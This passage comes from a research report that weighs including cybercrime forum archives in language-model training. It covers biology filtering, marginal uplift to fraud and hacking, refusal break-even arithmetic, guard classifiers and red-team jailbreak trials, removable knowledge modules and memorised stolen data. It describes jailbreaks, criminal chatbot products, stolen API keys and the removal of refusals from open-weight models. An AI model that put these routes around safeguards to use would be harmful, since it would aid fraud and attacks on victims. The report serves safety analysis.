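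Moonshot's test is also in-house and unpublished, so nobody else can run it. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined the older K3 using tests that included the public ExploitBench, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3's score is close to Moonshot's 33.3%, but the tests are different and the match may be a coincidence. Searches in December 2026 found no outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

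### Why hacking was harder to remove

Attacking software is mostly ordinary programming. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it fails to check its input, and write a program that exploits the mistake. A maintainer needs nearly all of the same skills to fix it. Moonshot deliberately kept these skills, and the released K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking at all, given how closely it is tied to defence. Hazardous biology also overlaps with ordinary biology, but much of it consists of particular facts in a distinctive vocabulary, which is why searching for a list of terms could find so many of the relevant pages.

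Models can also learn hacking skills through reinforcement learning. A model can test whether a program crashes and try again thousands of times, whereas it can't learn by trial and error how a virus mutates, because it has no laboratory. Removing exercises labelled as security takes away the most direct practice, but a model trained to find and fix bugs still learns much of what an attacker needs.

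Larger models may also be able to reconstruct what the filter removed, and K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, up to a 7,000-fold slowdown in their largest model, which had only 1.8 billion parameters. But that figure compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A much larger filtered model could lag far behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be capable enough to be dangerous. Nobody has measured how much a frontier model can reconstruct from harmless text alone.

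Differences between the tests probably account for part of the contrast as well. The biology questions tested recall, whereas Moonshot gave its model the source code and a hint. Moonshot's test was much closer to the biology test with abstracts in the prompt, which the filtered models also passed. The filter might have looked more successful if K3.1 Pro had been tested only on remembered facts about old exploits. Giving the biology models a library and a realistic project might have made filtering look less successful, although models of that size would have struggled with the project anyway.

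### What forum text has in common with each

Some forum text resembles the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues removed. It contains precise facts that a model can't derive by reasoning, such as the meaning of an obscure abbreviation, the name of a trusted seller or the trick that currently gets past one shop's fraud checks. Many of these facts appear in few other places. A developer could remove much of this material without a classifier by blocking the forums' addresses, but copies and quotations on ordinary websites would remain.

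Exposure to forum text helps a model most with obscure slang terms, which are also the terms that excluding the forums would remove most reliably. A developer who leaves out the forums to keep a model from learning criminal facts will also keep it from learning that slang, unless the slang comes from another source.

Much of the rest resembles hacking. A message to a fraud victim is ordinary persuasive writing, and malware is ordinary code with a harmful purpose. The handbag seller's listing needs no criminal knowledge. A model that has never read a forum can still learn these skills from marketing copy, novels and programming sites, and then practise the programming in reinforcement learning. Including the forums would therefore add little to these skills, which supports premise 4, and leaving them out would do little to weaken them.

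O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis about when filtering works. Filtering had worked on biology, but Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had found that models trained without harmful or toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering should work on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They think exposure to bad text can help with propensities, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, because these don't require precise knowledge. To support this, they attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than the unfiltered ones.

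The rule is hard to apply to a forum archive. It would seem to favour keeping the conversation and dropping the tutorials, but slang does not fit this division. Refusing a coded request is a propensity, but knowing that "umbrellas" are counterfeit handbags is precise knowledge from a small share of the documents, which is the sort that filtering removes. The division also assumes that the dangerous knowledge is in the tutorials. A tutorial on getting past a BIOS password may repeat a repair manual, while a one-line comment naming a shop that does not check for stolen cards could contain information found nowhere else in the training data.

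## Whether forum text would add to misuse

Premise 4 of the case for inclusion is that forum text prevents more harm than it enables. The harm it enables depends on marginal uplift, the help a model gives people that they cannot already get elsewhere. A model that repeats an alarming guide provides almost no uplift if anyone can find the guide in two minutes.

### Choosing a baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) divides the assessment into six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) mentions two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management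 Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

Offenders can already use the forums, public writing about security and released models. A developer deciding whether to include forum text will release a model either way, so the added risk is how much more an offender could do with a version trained on that text than with one trained without it. A direct test would give volunteers one version or the other and let half of each group search the forums as well. Searches in December 2026 found no such test, so the evidence comes from studies of what forums offer and of how offenders use ordinary models.

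### What forum readers already have

Many forums are easy to find. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) found 25 forums about stolen payment cards, 15 of them through Google. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) describes a forum with more than 3.5 million posts as "readily accessible". Much of the material is also free. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023), which uses the CrimeBB archive, describes material ranging from beginner lessons to working tools that people with little skill can use to start an attack.

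Fraud guides are cheap, although many are useless. Axios' *Hacking guides are cheap, plentiful and out of date* (2019) reports on 44,000 documents that the security company Terbium bought. Bundles cost $12.99 on average. Less than a quarter of the files were unique, only 5% dated from 2018 or later, and about 1,000 were copies of the same transcription of "The Anarchist's Cookbook". Some of the other files described techniques that would have worked when they were new.

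A model trained on such text could learn its mistakes. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019) describes how forum members learn eWhoring, a type of fraud, from free tutorials, paid e-books and private tuition. Some tutorials gave precise steps. Some members posted copied tutorials, presumably to earn reputation, and there were complaints that some tutorials were false. A forum member who is unsure about a tutorial can ask other members, but someone who gets the same advice from a chatbot may not find out where it came from.

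Hacking forums are also a poor source of advanced techniques. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* notes that new kinds of vulnerability come mostly from academics, security companies and government agencies, and rarely from the criminal underground. A model has probably learned more about advanced attacks from published research than it would from HackForums.

### Making scattered material usable

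Opponents of inclusion can reply that many people who could reach a forum could not use it, and that some forums exclude outsiders. The invite-only Russian-English forum that Mischinger and colleagues studied also reserves one section for its most privileged members. A model trained on its archive could explain a Russian thread in English to someone who was never invited. Anyone who has the text can already translate it with software (the researchers used Google Translate), so the model would mainly give uninvited people access to the forum's content.

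A model could also acquire a combination of knowledge that few forum members have. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum modelled on Reddit. It sorts the communities into six stages of fraud: technical tools, stolen data, techniques, forged identities, attacks on banks and money laundering. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage, and 89 posted in all of the last three stages and at least one of the first three. A model trained on the archive would learn from all six stages, although members may also read about stages they don't post in.

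Most of these accounts did not last long. The typical account active in fewer than three stages wrote two posts or comments and was active for less than a day. Some people presumably found what they wanted, while others gave up, and a chatbot that kept answering questions might have kept the second group going. But the archive has little text on the stages where they might need the most help. The three later stages supplied only 9.2% of the text, even though posts about laundering drew more replies than any others, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of laundering.

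Studies of biology show that a model can help people use information that is already public. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a 2024 trial, teams with a model and the web did not do significantly better than teams with the web alone. A 2026 study of 57 novices found that models raised their accuracy on computer-based biology tasks 4.16-fold, but it used better models and different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a useful study design that compares novices with models, novices without them, experts, and models alone.

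These results only partly support the reply. Explaining and organising material is a general ability, so a capable model could do it with a forum thread that someone pastes into the prompt, even without training on forum text. Such training makes the most difference for people who cannot get the thread or do not know it exists.

### How offenders use ordinary models

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* covers 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, of which researchers analysed about 3,200 closely. They found little sign that chatbots helped novices overcome a lack of skill. Novices got more out of ready-made scripts, while members who could already program used chatbots for ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Newcomers also valued the company of other members, which a chatbot could not replace, as much as the knowledge.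 When the researchers looked again in July 2026, members had widely adopted Claude for general programming, but beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of it.

This study covers forums that anyone can join, and people who have found a profitable use for AI have little reason to announce it. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, drew on a wider range of sites, including some that vet new members. They analysed 163 conversations from the first seven months of 2025 and found growing curiosity about AI, but also doubts about whether it worked and whether offenders could use it safely. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that adoption was concentrated in fraud, scams and the manipulation of victims, and that many users were trying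 out mainstream tools to draft messages.

On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in only 0.30% of posts and comments. The hacking community accounted for 62% of these, and the communities for attacking banks and laundering money had eight mentions between them. A search for 32 terms will miss people who use a chatbot without naming it, but there is little sign in these numbers that AI has transformed fraud. Forum members seem less sure that little has changed. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports on an analysis by the security company Sophos, which found that hackers feared losing work to AI.

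The models sold to criminals are the nearest thing to a market test of forum-trained AI. *Malla* (2024) lists services from 2023 such as WormGPT, at €109 a month, and Evil-GPT, at $10. Sellers often advertised that they had retrained their models on cybercrime data. In the threads behind *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, however, members mostly asked for free access, and the researchers saw no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with these products. People who said they had developed one of them admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. (Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions.)

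Interest in these products has declined since early 2024. In *AI-as-a-service*, Sandle (2026) describes a criminal market that now deals more in prompts, tools and access than in new models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that one hacking tool on sale runs on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to an AI company.

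Buyers have apparently preferred a strong general model to a weak one supposedly trained on criminal data. This suggests that general ability matters more to them than such training, but it is a poor test of what forum text would add, because some sellers had probably done no retraining and GPT-J would have been a weak assistant whatever its training data. A leading developer that added forum archives would be offering a strong general model trained on criminal text, which no criminal seller has been able to offer.

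### Fraud, drugs and hacking

Much of the specialised knowledge used in fraud, such as which trick gets past which check, quickly goes out of date. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026), which sells anti-fraud services, studied dark web discussions and concluded that fraudsters struggle most with controls such as device fingerprinting and live checks that a real person is in front of the camera. If that is right, they need ways around current defences, and a model's training data is soon too old to include them. They also need persuasive messages, but any good model can write those without training on forum text. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* relays a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that criminal networks use generative AI to personalise fraud on a large scale, for instance by posing as bank helpdesks.

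There is much less evidence on drugs. Searches in December 2026 found no study of how people learn from drug forums, with or without a model. Chemistry goes out of date far more slowly than a trick for beating a shop's fraud checks, so an old archive would stay more useful, and forum text might add more to misuse here than in fraud. But Dread also has discussions of harm reduction, which is advice on making drug use less dangerous. A model that knows street names could give better safety advice to someone who has already taken something. Refusing to help that person would be wrong, and a calculation that counts only refusals misses this benefit.

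Existing models already help skilled people a great deal with hacking. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours to break into a test network. They paired participants by experience and gave one person in each pair a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. Participants earned from 1 point for a minor discovery to 8 for taking over a machine completely.

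| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tested targets they had no permission to test | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, so they were hardly beginners. The highest individual score (158) came from someone working without the model. The model working alone scored 76 but never reached the internal network. These results fit the forum research, in which AI mostly helped people who already had some skill. The baseline is also high because anyone can download this model. To add to misuse, forum text would have to make a new model more useful to attackers than this one, and much of what hacking forums offer is ready-made tools that attackers can download directly.

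### A break-even calculation

Forum text therefore probably adds little to misuse in hacking and in much of fraud. Whether the addition is small enough depends on how many more requests the model refuses, which an invented example can show. Let d be the share of malicious requests that a model catches, and u the harm that each missed request enables. The expected harm per malicious request is then

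(1 − d) × u

Suppose forum text raises d from 0.60 to 0.70. Out of 100 malicious requests, the model then misses 30 instead of 40. If each missed request caused 3 units of harm before and 4 units after, the total would be 120 in both cases. Including forum text therefore reduces harm only if u rises by less than a third. In general, the new u divided by the old u must be less than (1 − old d) / (1 − new d).

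| Share caught before | Share caught after | Largest rise in u before inclusion does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 5.3% |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 25% |

The last row shows that a gain of one percentage point matters more to a developer whose model already catches nearly everything, because it removes a fifth of the misses.

The calculation assumes that the number of malicious requests stays the same, that the model refuses every one it detects, and that people who are refused do not get the same help elsewhere. If criminals hear that the model can answer questions about their trade and send 10% more requests, the limit in the first row falls from 33% to 21%.

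An increase of ten points is also optimistic. The earlier rough estimate was that forum text would raise refusals of coded requests by 1 to 2 points, which would allow u to rise by only 2.6–5.3%. The limit may be even lower, because refusals would rise only for coded requests, while knowledge from the forums could also help people who ask plainly and get past the refusals some other way. If a tenth of malicious requests are coded and the model refuses ten percentage points more of those, d rises by one point overall.

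A rise in u of 2.6% would be very hard to detect. In the study by Yu and colleagues, access to the model added about 39 points on average. If those points measured harm, a 2.6% rise would be about 1 more point, and no study of 40 people with such varied scores could detect that. The evidence that forum text adds little is reasonable, but it cannot show that forum text adds less than the 2.6% limit. Premise 4 therefore remains unproven even for a model that keeps its refusals.

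### Hosted and open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep improving d after release by retraining its guard classifiers, closing accounts and blocking jailbreaks as they spread. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reports that since late 2024 forum members have found jailbreaks for mainstream models hard to come by, and that the ones they find usually work for a few days or a week. The paper concludes that such safeguards discourage large-scale misuse, though a determined person can get around them. A stolen API key does not remove the safeguards, because it gives the thief access to the same restricted model through someone else's account.

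If every malicious user of an open-weight model removes its refusals, d is close to zero whether or not the model was trained on forum text. Expected harm per request is then u, so any rise in u increases expected harm, with no extra refusals to offset it.

Not every malicious user will switch to a copy of the model without refusals. If a share s of malicious requests goes to such copies, the share caught falls from d to (1 − s) × d. In the generous case, forum text raises d from 0.60 to 0.70. If half of malicious requests then go to copies without refusals, u can rise by at most 7.7% before including the text does net harm. If nine in ten do, the limit is 1.1%.

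Two things might weaken this contrast. Forum members who run open-weight models on their own machines complain that these models are slower and much less useful than hosted ones, which limits how many people switch. That could change quickly, given how much an open-weight model helped the hackers in the controlled study. Leaving forum text out of pretraining also does not stop a group from retraining the model on its own archive, although most people whom the text would help may well lack the archive, skill or patience to do so.

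The developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall it after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that comparing a model with baselines at release does not settle how much harm it could do later, since further training can weaken its safeguards, and recommends evaluating again when circumstances change. If a later evaluation shows that forum text made the model more dangerous, the developer can leave the text out of the next version, but people will still have the copies they downloaded. A business that hosts the model for customers can keep the refusals in place, but someone it turns away can download the model and remove them.

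## Ways to gain recognition without teaching the main model

A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse coded requests could train a separate classifier on the slang, or give the chatbot definitions from a glossary when a message contains it. Other methods train the main model on the forum text, but rewrite the text first or confine what the model learns from it to parts of the model that the developer can delete. If any of these methods protects about as well as including forum archives in pretraining, at lower cost or risk, premise 5 is false.

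### Training a guard on the slang

The most direct alternative is to train a guard classifier on forum posts and exclude those posts from the main model's training data. The classifier outputs only a score or a label, so it is little help to a criminal even if it was trained on thousands of tutorials.

HarmFormer, the web page filter built by Mendu and colleagues, shows how developers make such a classifier, although it screens training data rather than conversations. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and refined them against 491 pages that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o then labelled 3 million web pages, and the researchers used about 253,000 of these to train a model with 149 million parameters, small enough to screen a huge collection with little compute. The labelled pages mattered more than the choice of model. An existing hate speech classifier scored an F1 of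 0.39 on the test pages. After training on the new labels, it scored 0.81, close to HarmFormer's 0.85.

HarmFormer labels each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. A topical page discusses the harm without promoting it, as a company's introduction to ethical hacking does. A toxic page encourages the harm or explains how to do it. A guard for slang would need the topical category too. If its training data contained only criminal posts and unrelated ordinary text, it would probably learn to flag any mention of installing a rat, and would block security analysts along with criminals. Even with three categories, most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported something harmful. GPT-4o had trouble with the same pages, so HarmFormer probably learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

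The closest test of a guard trained on jargon comes from finance, medicine and law. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "haircut", which in finance is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be planning to mislead investors, but a guard that recognises only the ordinary meaning will miss this. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless requests based on them. Three other models labelled the results, and the researchers kept an example only if at least two agreed on the exact kind of harm.

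The finished guard had an F1 of 93.3% on harmful requests in these fields, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, a leading general guard. Without the specialist examples, the same guard scored 85.3%, so those examples account for nearly all of its lead over WildGuard. They helped less when the guard judged answers instead of requests, raising its F1 only from 92.0% to 92.7%. An answer about hiding haircuts probably makes the purpose plain, but the handbag seller's listing would not, because it would mention only umbrellas.

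These results may be somewhat inflated, since the test requests came from the same process as the training requests. Criminal slang would also be harder to collect than financial terms, which Wikipedia explains. A guard for slang would need real posts, and Song and colleagues' drug slang detector shows that a small model can learn from them.

### Whether the guard is enough

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guards trained on synthetic conversations. Language models write these conversations to match a "constitution", a set of rules for what to allow and block. The first version (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a system of that type with three newer designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They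 paid people to try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as a serious failure if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five.

| Design | Computation, relative to the old design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
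| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together helps detect coded language, because an answer full of substituted words may look harmless without the request that set up the code. The last design looks best overall, although its failure rate is estimated from a single failure in about 198,000 attempts.

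That design has a weakness if the main model has not learned the slang. Its first stage is a probe that checks each exchange using the main model's activations, and only the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags go on to the separate classifier. If the main model interprets the seller's umbrellas as real ones, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to detect, and the message will never reach the classifier that has learned the slang. The probe might still react to coined words such as "ewhoring", since activations also reflect the words themselves.

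A developer could avoid this problem by sending every exchange to a small separate classifier first, as the third design does. That takes about eight times as much computation as the probe design but still far less than the old design. Keeping the slang out of the main model therefore requires extra computation for every exchange, though probably an acceptable amount. Nobody has tested either design on criminal slang.

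A guard also cannot improve the main model's answers. If a user knows a drug only by its street name, the main model still has to identify the drug to give safety advice about it.

### Putting a glossary in the prompt

A glossary could help with both problems. A program would check each message for known slang and add the matching definitions to the prompt. It could also add a few example posts, which helped Llama a great deal with incel terms. The developer could write the definitions without copying any tutorials.

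Adding the whole glossary to every prompt would be wasteful. At an assumed 25 tokens per entry, a glossary of the 3,462 terms that Yuan and colleagues found would add about 87,000 tokens to every request. Adding only the entries that match words in the prompt would use far fewer tokens, but ordinary words that are also in the glossary, such as "umbrella", would cause many false matches, and the model might treat harmless requests as suspicious.

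Incomplete guidance can also make a model worse at spotting coded language. Firoozfar and colleagues compared their description of eleven ways to encode a meaning with four older lists. Two of the older lists lowered GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 0.771 with no list to about 0.75, and three of the four lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The researchers think the lists covered too few kinds of encoding, and a model told to look for certain kinds may well pay less attention to others. A glossary that is missing the newest terms could have a similar effect, although the study did not test glossaries.

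When GPT-5.4 had to mark the coded phrases themselves, the full description raised recall from 0.483 to 0.623 but lowered precision from 0.791 to 0.707. The description also helped in a language it wasn't written for, raising GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 0.496 to 0.672 on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. General advice about how people hide meanings may therefore need less upkeep than a list of terms.

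Models can help with that upkeep. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a model only needs to find a few of the posts containing a new slang term for researchers to recognise the term and add it to their list. Someone still has to check what the model finds, and may have to read the forums, but the main model does not need to be trained on forum text.

### Updating the guard from live traffic

A guard can also learn from the requests it receives. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026 to update a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. The system looks for familiar harms in an unfamiliar form and for kinds of harm the guard has never learned.

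Staff supply many of the new cases themselves, from customer complaints, internal tests and published research. The system also searches the traffic for conversations unlike anything in the guard's training data. It turns each conversation into a vector and compares it with the ten most similar training examples. The novelty score of conversation x is

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, x′))

where the sum runs over those ten examples x′. The score is zero if all ten point in exactly the same direction as x, and rises as they diverge. The system sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data and groups similar ones. Once a group has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it represents a new threat.

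If it does, language models write about 4,000 practice examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones, so the guard cannot tell them apart by topic alone. The current guard classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example where the guard is wrong or uncertain, and only some of the easy ones. It then retrains the guard on all the accumulated examples. The system deploys the new version if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

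A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed twice on the 15th, which involved a language with little training data, and staff took over. In one round, the guard learned to catch requests for help with gambling. Its detection rate rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and its false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

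A false positive rate of 1.5% would still be high for a public chatbot. Suppose that 100 of a million requests seek help with illegal gambling. The guard would catch about 99 of them, but at the test's false positive rate it would also block about 15,000 harmless requests. The real number should be lower, since most everyday requests are probably easier to judge than the harmless ones in the test. Anthropic's newest design would refuse about 500 requests in a million.

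For coded requests, live traffic has one clear advantage over a forum archive because it records how people write to chatbots rather than how forum members write to each other. But none of the six threats in the published tests was slang. The search for unusual conversations might miss the handbag seller, because a message about listing umbrellas resembles thousands of ordinary messages from shopkeepers. It would also miss a term that two people invented for one exchange, since no group of 30 would form. The system so far handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't detect a code that someone sets up over several messages.

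### Rewriting or labelling the text

The methods in *Safety Pretraining* change the main model's training data. Maini and colleagues trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had scored for harm, then scored their web text with both the classifier and a larger language model. They used the higher of the two scores because they preferred treating a safe page as harmful to missing a harmful one. They rewrote harmful passages, created refusal dialogues and added harm tags. They also had a model turn the dialogues into articles about why the harmful behaviour is wrong.

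Immediately after safety training, all the models, including the one pretrained on raw web text, refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the researchers trained them further on harmless school mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this further training.

| Pretraining text | Success rate of harmful requests |
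|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added, with a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

The rise to 43.8% is some of the better evidence for exposure, since the model trained only on the safest text was easier to misuse than the one trained on everything. The later rows suggest that raw harmful text is not the best form of exposure. Timing also mattered. When the researchers introduced the tags only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

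For forum posts, refusal dialogues look more promising than rewritten passages, which may lose the slang. A dialogue could keep the seller's words in the request and have the assistant explain what they mean and decline. The model would learn the term without reading how to do anything with it. The model that writes the dialogues would need a glossary to explain the slang correctly, and nobody has tried such dialogues with slang. Tags would be simpler because they leave the slang unchanged, but they also leave a tutorial's instructions intact.

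These methods take effort before training, and the slang would still go out of date. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, though a forum archive would need far less. Developers whose models are never trained further might also see little benefit, because the models differed so little before further training. The methods suit open-weight models better, since users often train those further. However, users can easily switch off some of the protection, because the search that avoids harm tags is a separate procedure.

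### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, lets a model learn from sensitive text but keeps much of the knowledge where the developer can delete it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

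output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off.

The method controls which parts of the model change during training. When the training text is about viruses, the model uses both its core and its virology module to predict the next word. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so the module learns most of what is specific to virology. Training on general text adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. To remove a subject, the developer deletes its module.

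The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Most of the tests covered the five with at most one module on. In these, GRAM performed about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, and training those models took five times as much computation. GRAM also worked with all four modules on, although it had never trained that way.

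The researchers repeated the comparison with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With a subject's module off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

GRAM works better than data filtering when labels are missing, as they would be for forum posts copied onto ordinary websites. The researchers hid the labels on half of the training data and measured how well each model predicted text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. The model trained on filtered data matched one that was 85% of the way through, because the unlabelled texts stayed in its training data. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas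 a real classifier would more often miss the texts that are hardest to recognise, including those in slang.

A module for forum text would not by itself separate slang from know-how, because the model would have both when the module was on and lose much of both when it was off. A developer could train the module on tutorials and the core on conversation, but would need reliable labels for individual posts. Alternatively, the model could process each request with the module on to judge whether it is harmful, then write the answer with the module off. This would work somewhat like a built-in guard, but each request would have to be processed twice, and nobody has tested the method.

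Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not what they can do, and nobody knows whether post-training would weaken the separation. Some abilities, probably including hacking, may also be too closely tied to general knowledge to confine.

GRAM is still one of the few options for open-weight models, because a developer can delete the modules before release. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called GRAM a promising way to make such models safer. The deleted knowledge was hard to restore in the experiments, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each subject, and a billion-token forum archive is about 2,000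 times larger.

### Comparing the options

For a model that a company hosts itself, premise 5 looks weak. By the earlier rough estimate, forum text in pretraining might raise refusals of coded requests by a point or two. A guard trained on real posts, combined with a glossary for the main model, could plausibly raise them as much and would be far easier to update. This is a judgement, because no one has compared the two approaches directly.

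Users can run an open-weight model without a guard or a glossary, just as they can remove its refusals, so the developer's most useful choice is what to leave out of the training data or delete before release.

| Option | Recognition | Misuse | Upkeep | Fit for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text in pretraining | Helps with obscure terms in the archive | Teaches know-how as well as slang | Needs further training of the main model | Poor: refusals are removable, know-how stays |
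| Guard trained on forum text | Good for known terms if it sees every request | Adds little | Retrain the guard | Poor: users can leave it out |
| Glossary in the prompt | Good for listed terms, but gaps may mislead | Adds vocabulary, not tutorials | Edit entries at any time | Poor: users can leave it out |
| Guard updated from traffic | Good for terms in wide use, weak for rare ones | Adds little | 16–24 hours per new threat | Poor: the developer does not see the traffic |
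| Rewritten or labelled text | Untested on slang | Rewriting can drop instructions, labels leave them in | Needs further training of the main model | Fair: some protection survives further training |
| Removable modules | Good only while the module is on | Lower once the module is gone | Needs training to add new text | Good for limiting know-how, but recognition goes too |

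## Personal data, stolen material and planted text

Some objections to forum text would apply even if training on it greatly improved refusals. The archives contain information that criminals stole from other people, and a model may repeat it. The law and researchers' data-sharing terms limit how developers can use the archives. Forum members can also write posts intended to corrupt models trained on them.

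### Memorisation

A model memorises part of its training text when it stores it closely enough to repeat it. Suppose a seller of counterfeit handbags posts a buyer's name, address and card number. A model can predict most text from general patterns, such as grammar or the way people describe handbags. A card number follows no such pattern, so the model can only get it right by storing it. A number that appears once in the training text usually can't be recovered, but each repetition makes recovery more likely. After enough repetitions, someone who types the buyer's name and street may get the rest of the address and the card number.

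Forum text is repetitive because forum software often copies a post into every reply that quotes it, and members repost leaked lists. If the buyer's details appear 40 times in an archive and the developer trains on the archive five times, the model is trained on those details 200 times. Repeating an archive to make up for its small size therefore makes the stolen details easier to extract.

Illegal images are less of a problem for a model trained only on text. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's crawler, for example, records where a post contains an image but does not download it. But links stay in the text, and a model can memorise a link to abuse images just as it can memorise a password.

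A guard classifier would not repeat stolen details to users, but its developer still has to collect and process the posts, which raises many of the same legal questions.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to have a lawful basis. Article 10 adds that an organisation may process data "relating to criminal convictions and offences" only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides appropriate safeguards. Britain has almost the same rule. According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, processing that relies on authorisation by domestic law must meet one of the conditions in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018.

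It is unclear how much of a forum archive Article 10 covers. Someone who writes under a pseudonym about disguising malware may be admitting to an offence, but the post is personal data only if someone could identify the writer. Police and rivals sometimes unmask forum members, and a developer cannot check millions of posts one by one. Victims' names and addresses are personal data, so the developer needs a lawful basis to process them whatever Article 10 covers.

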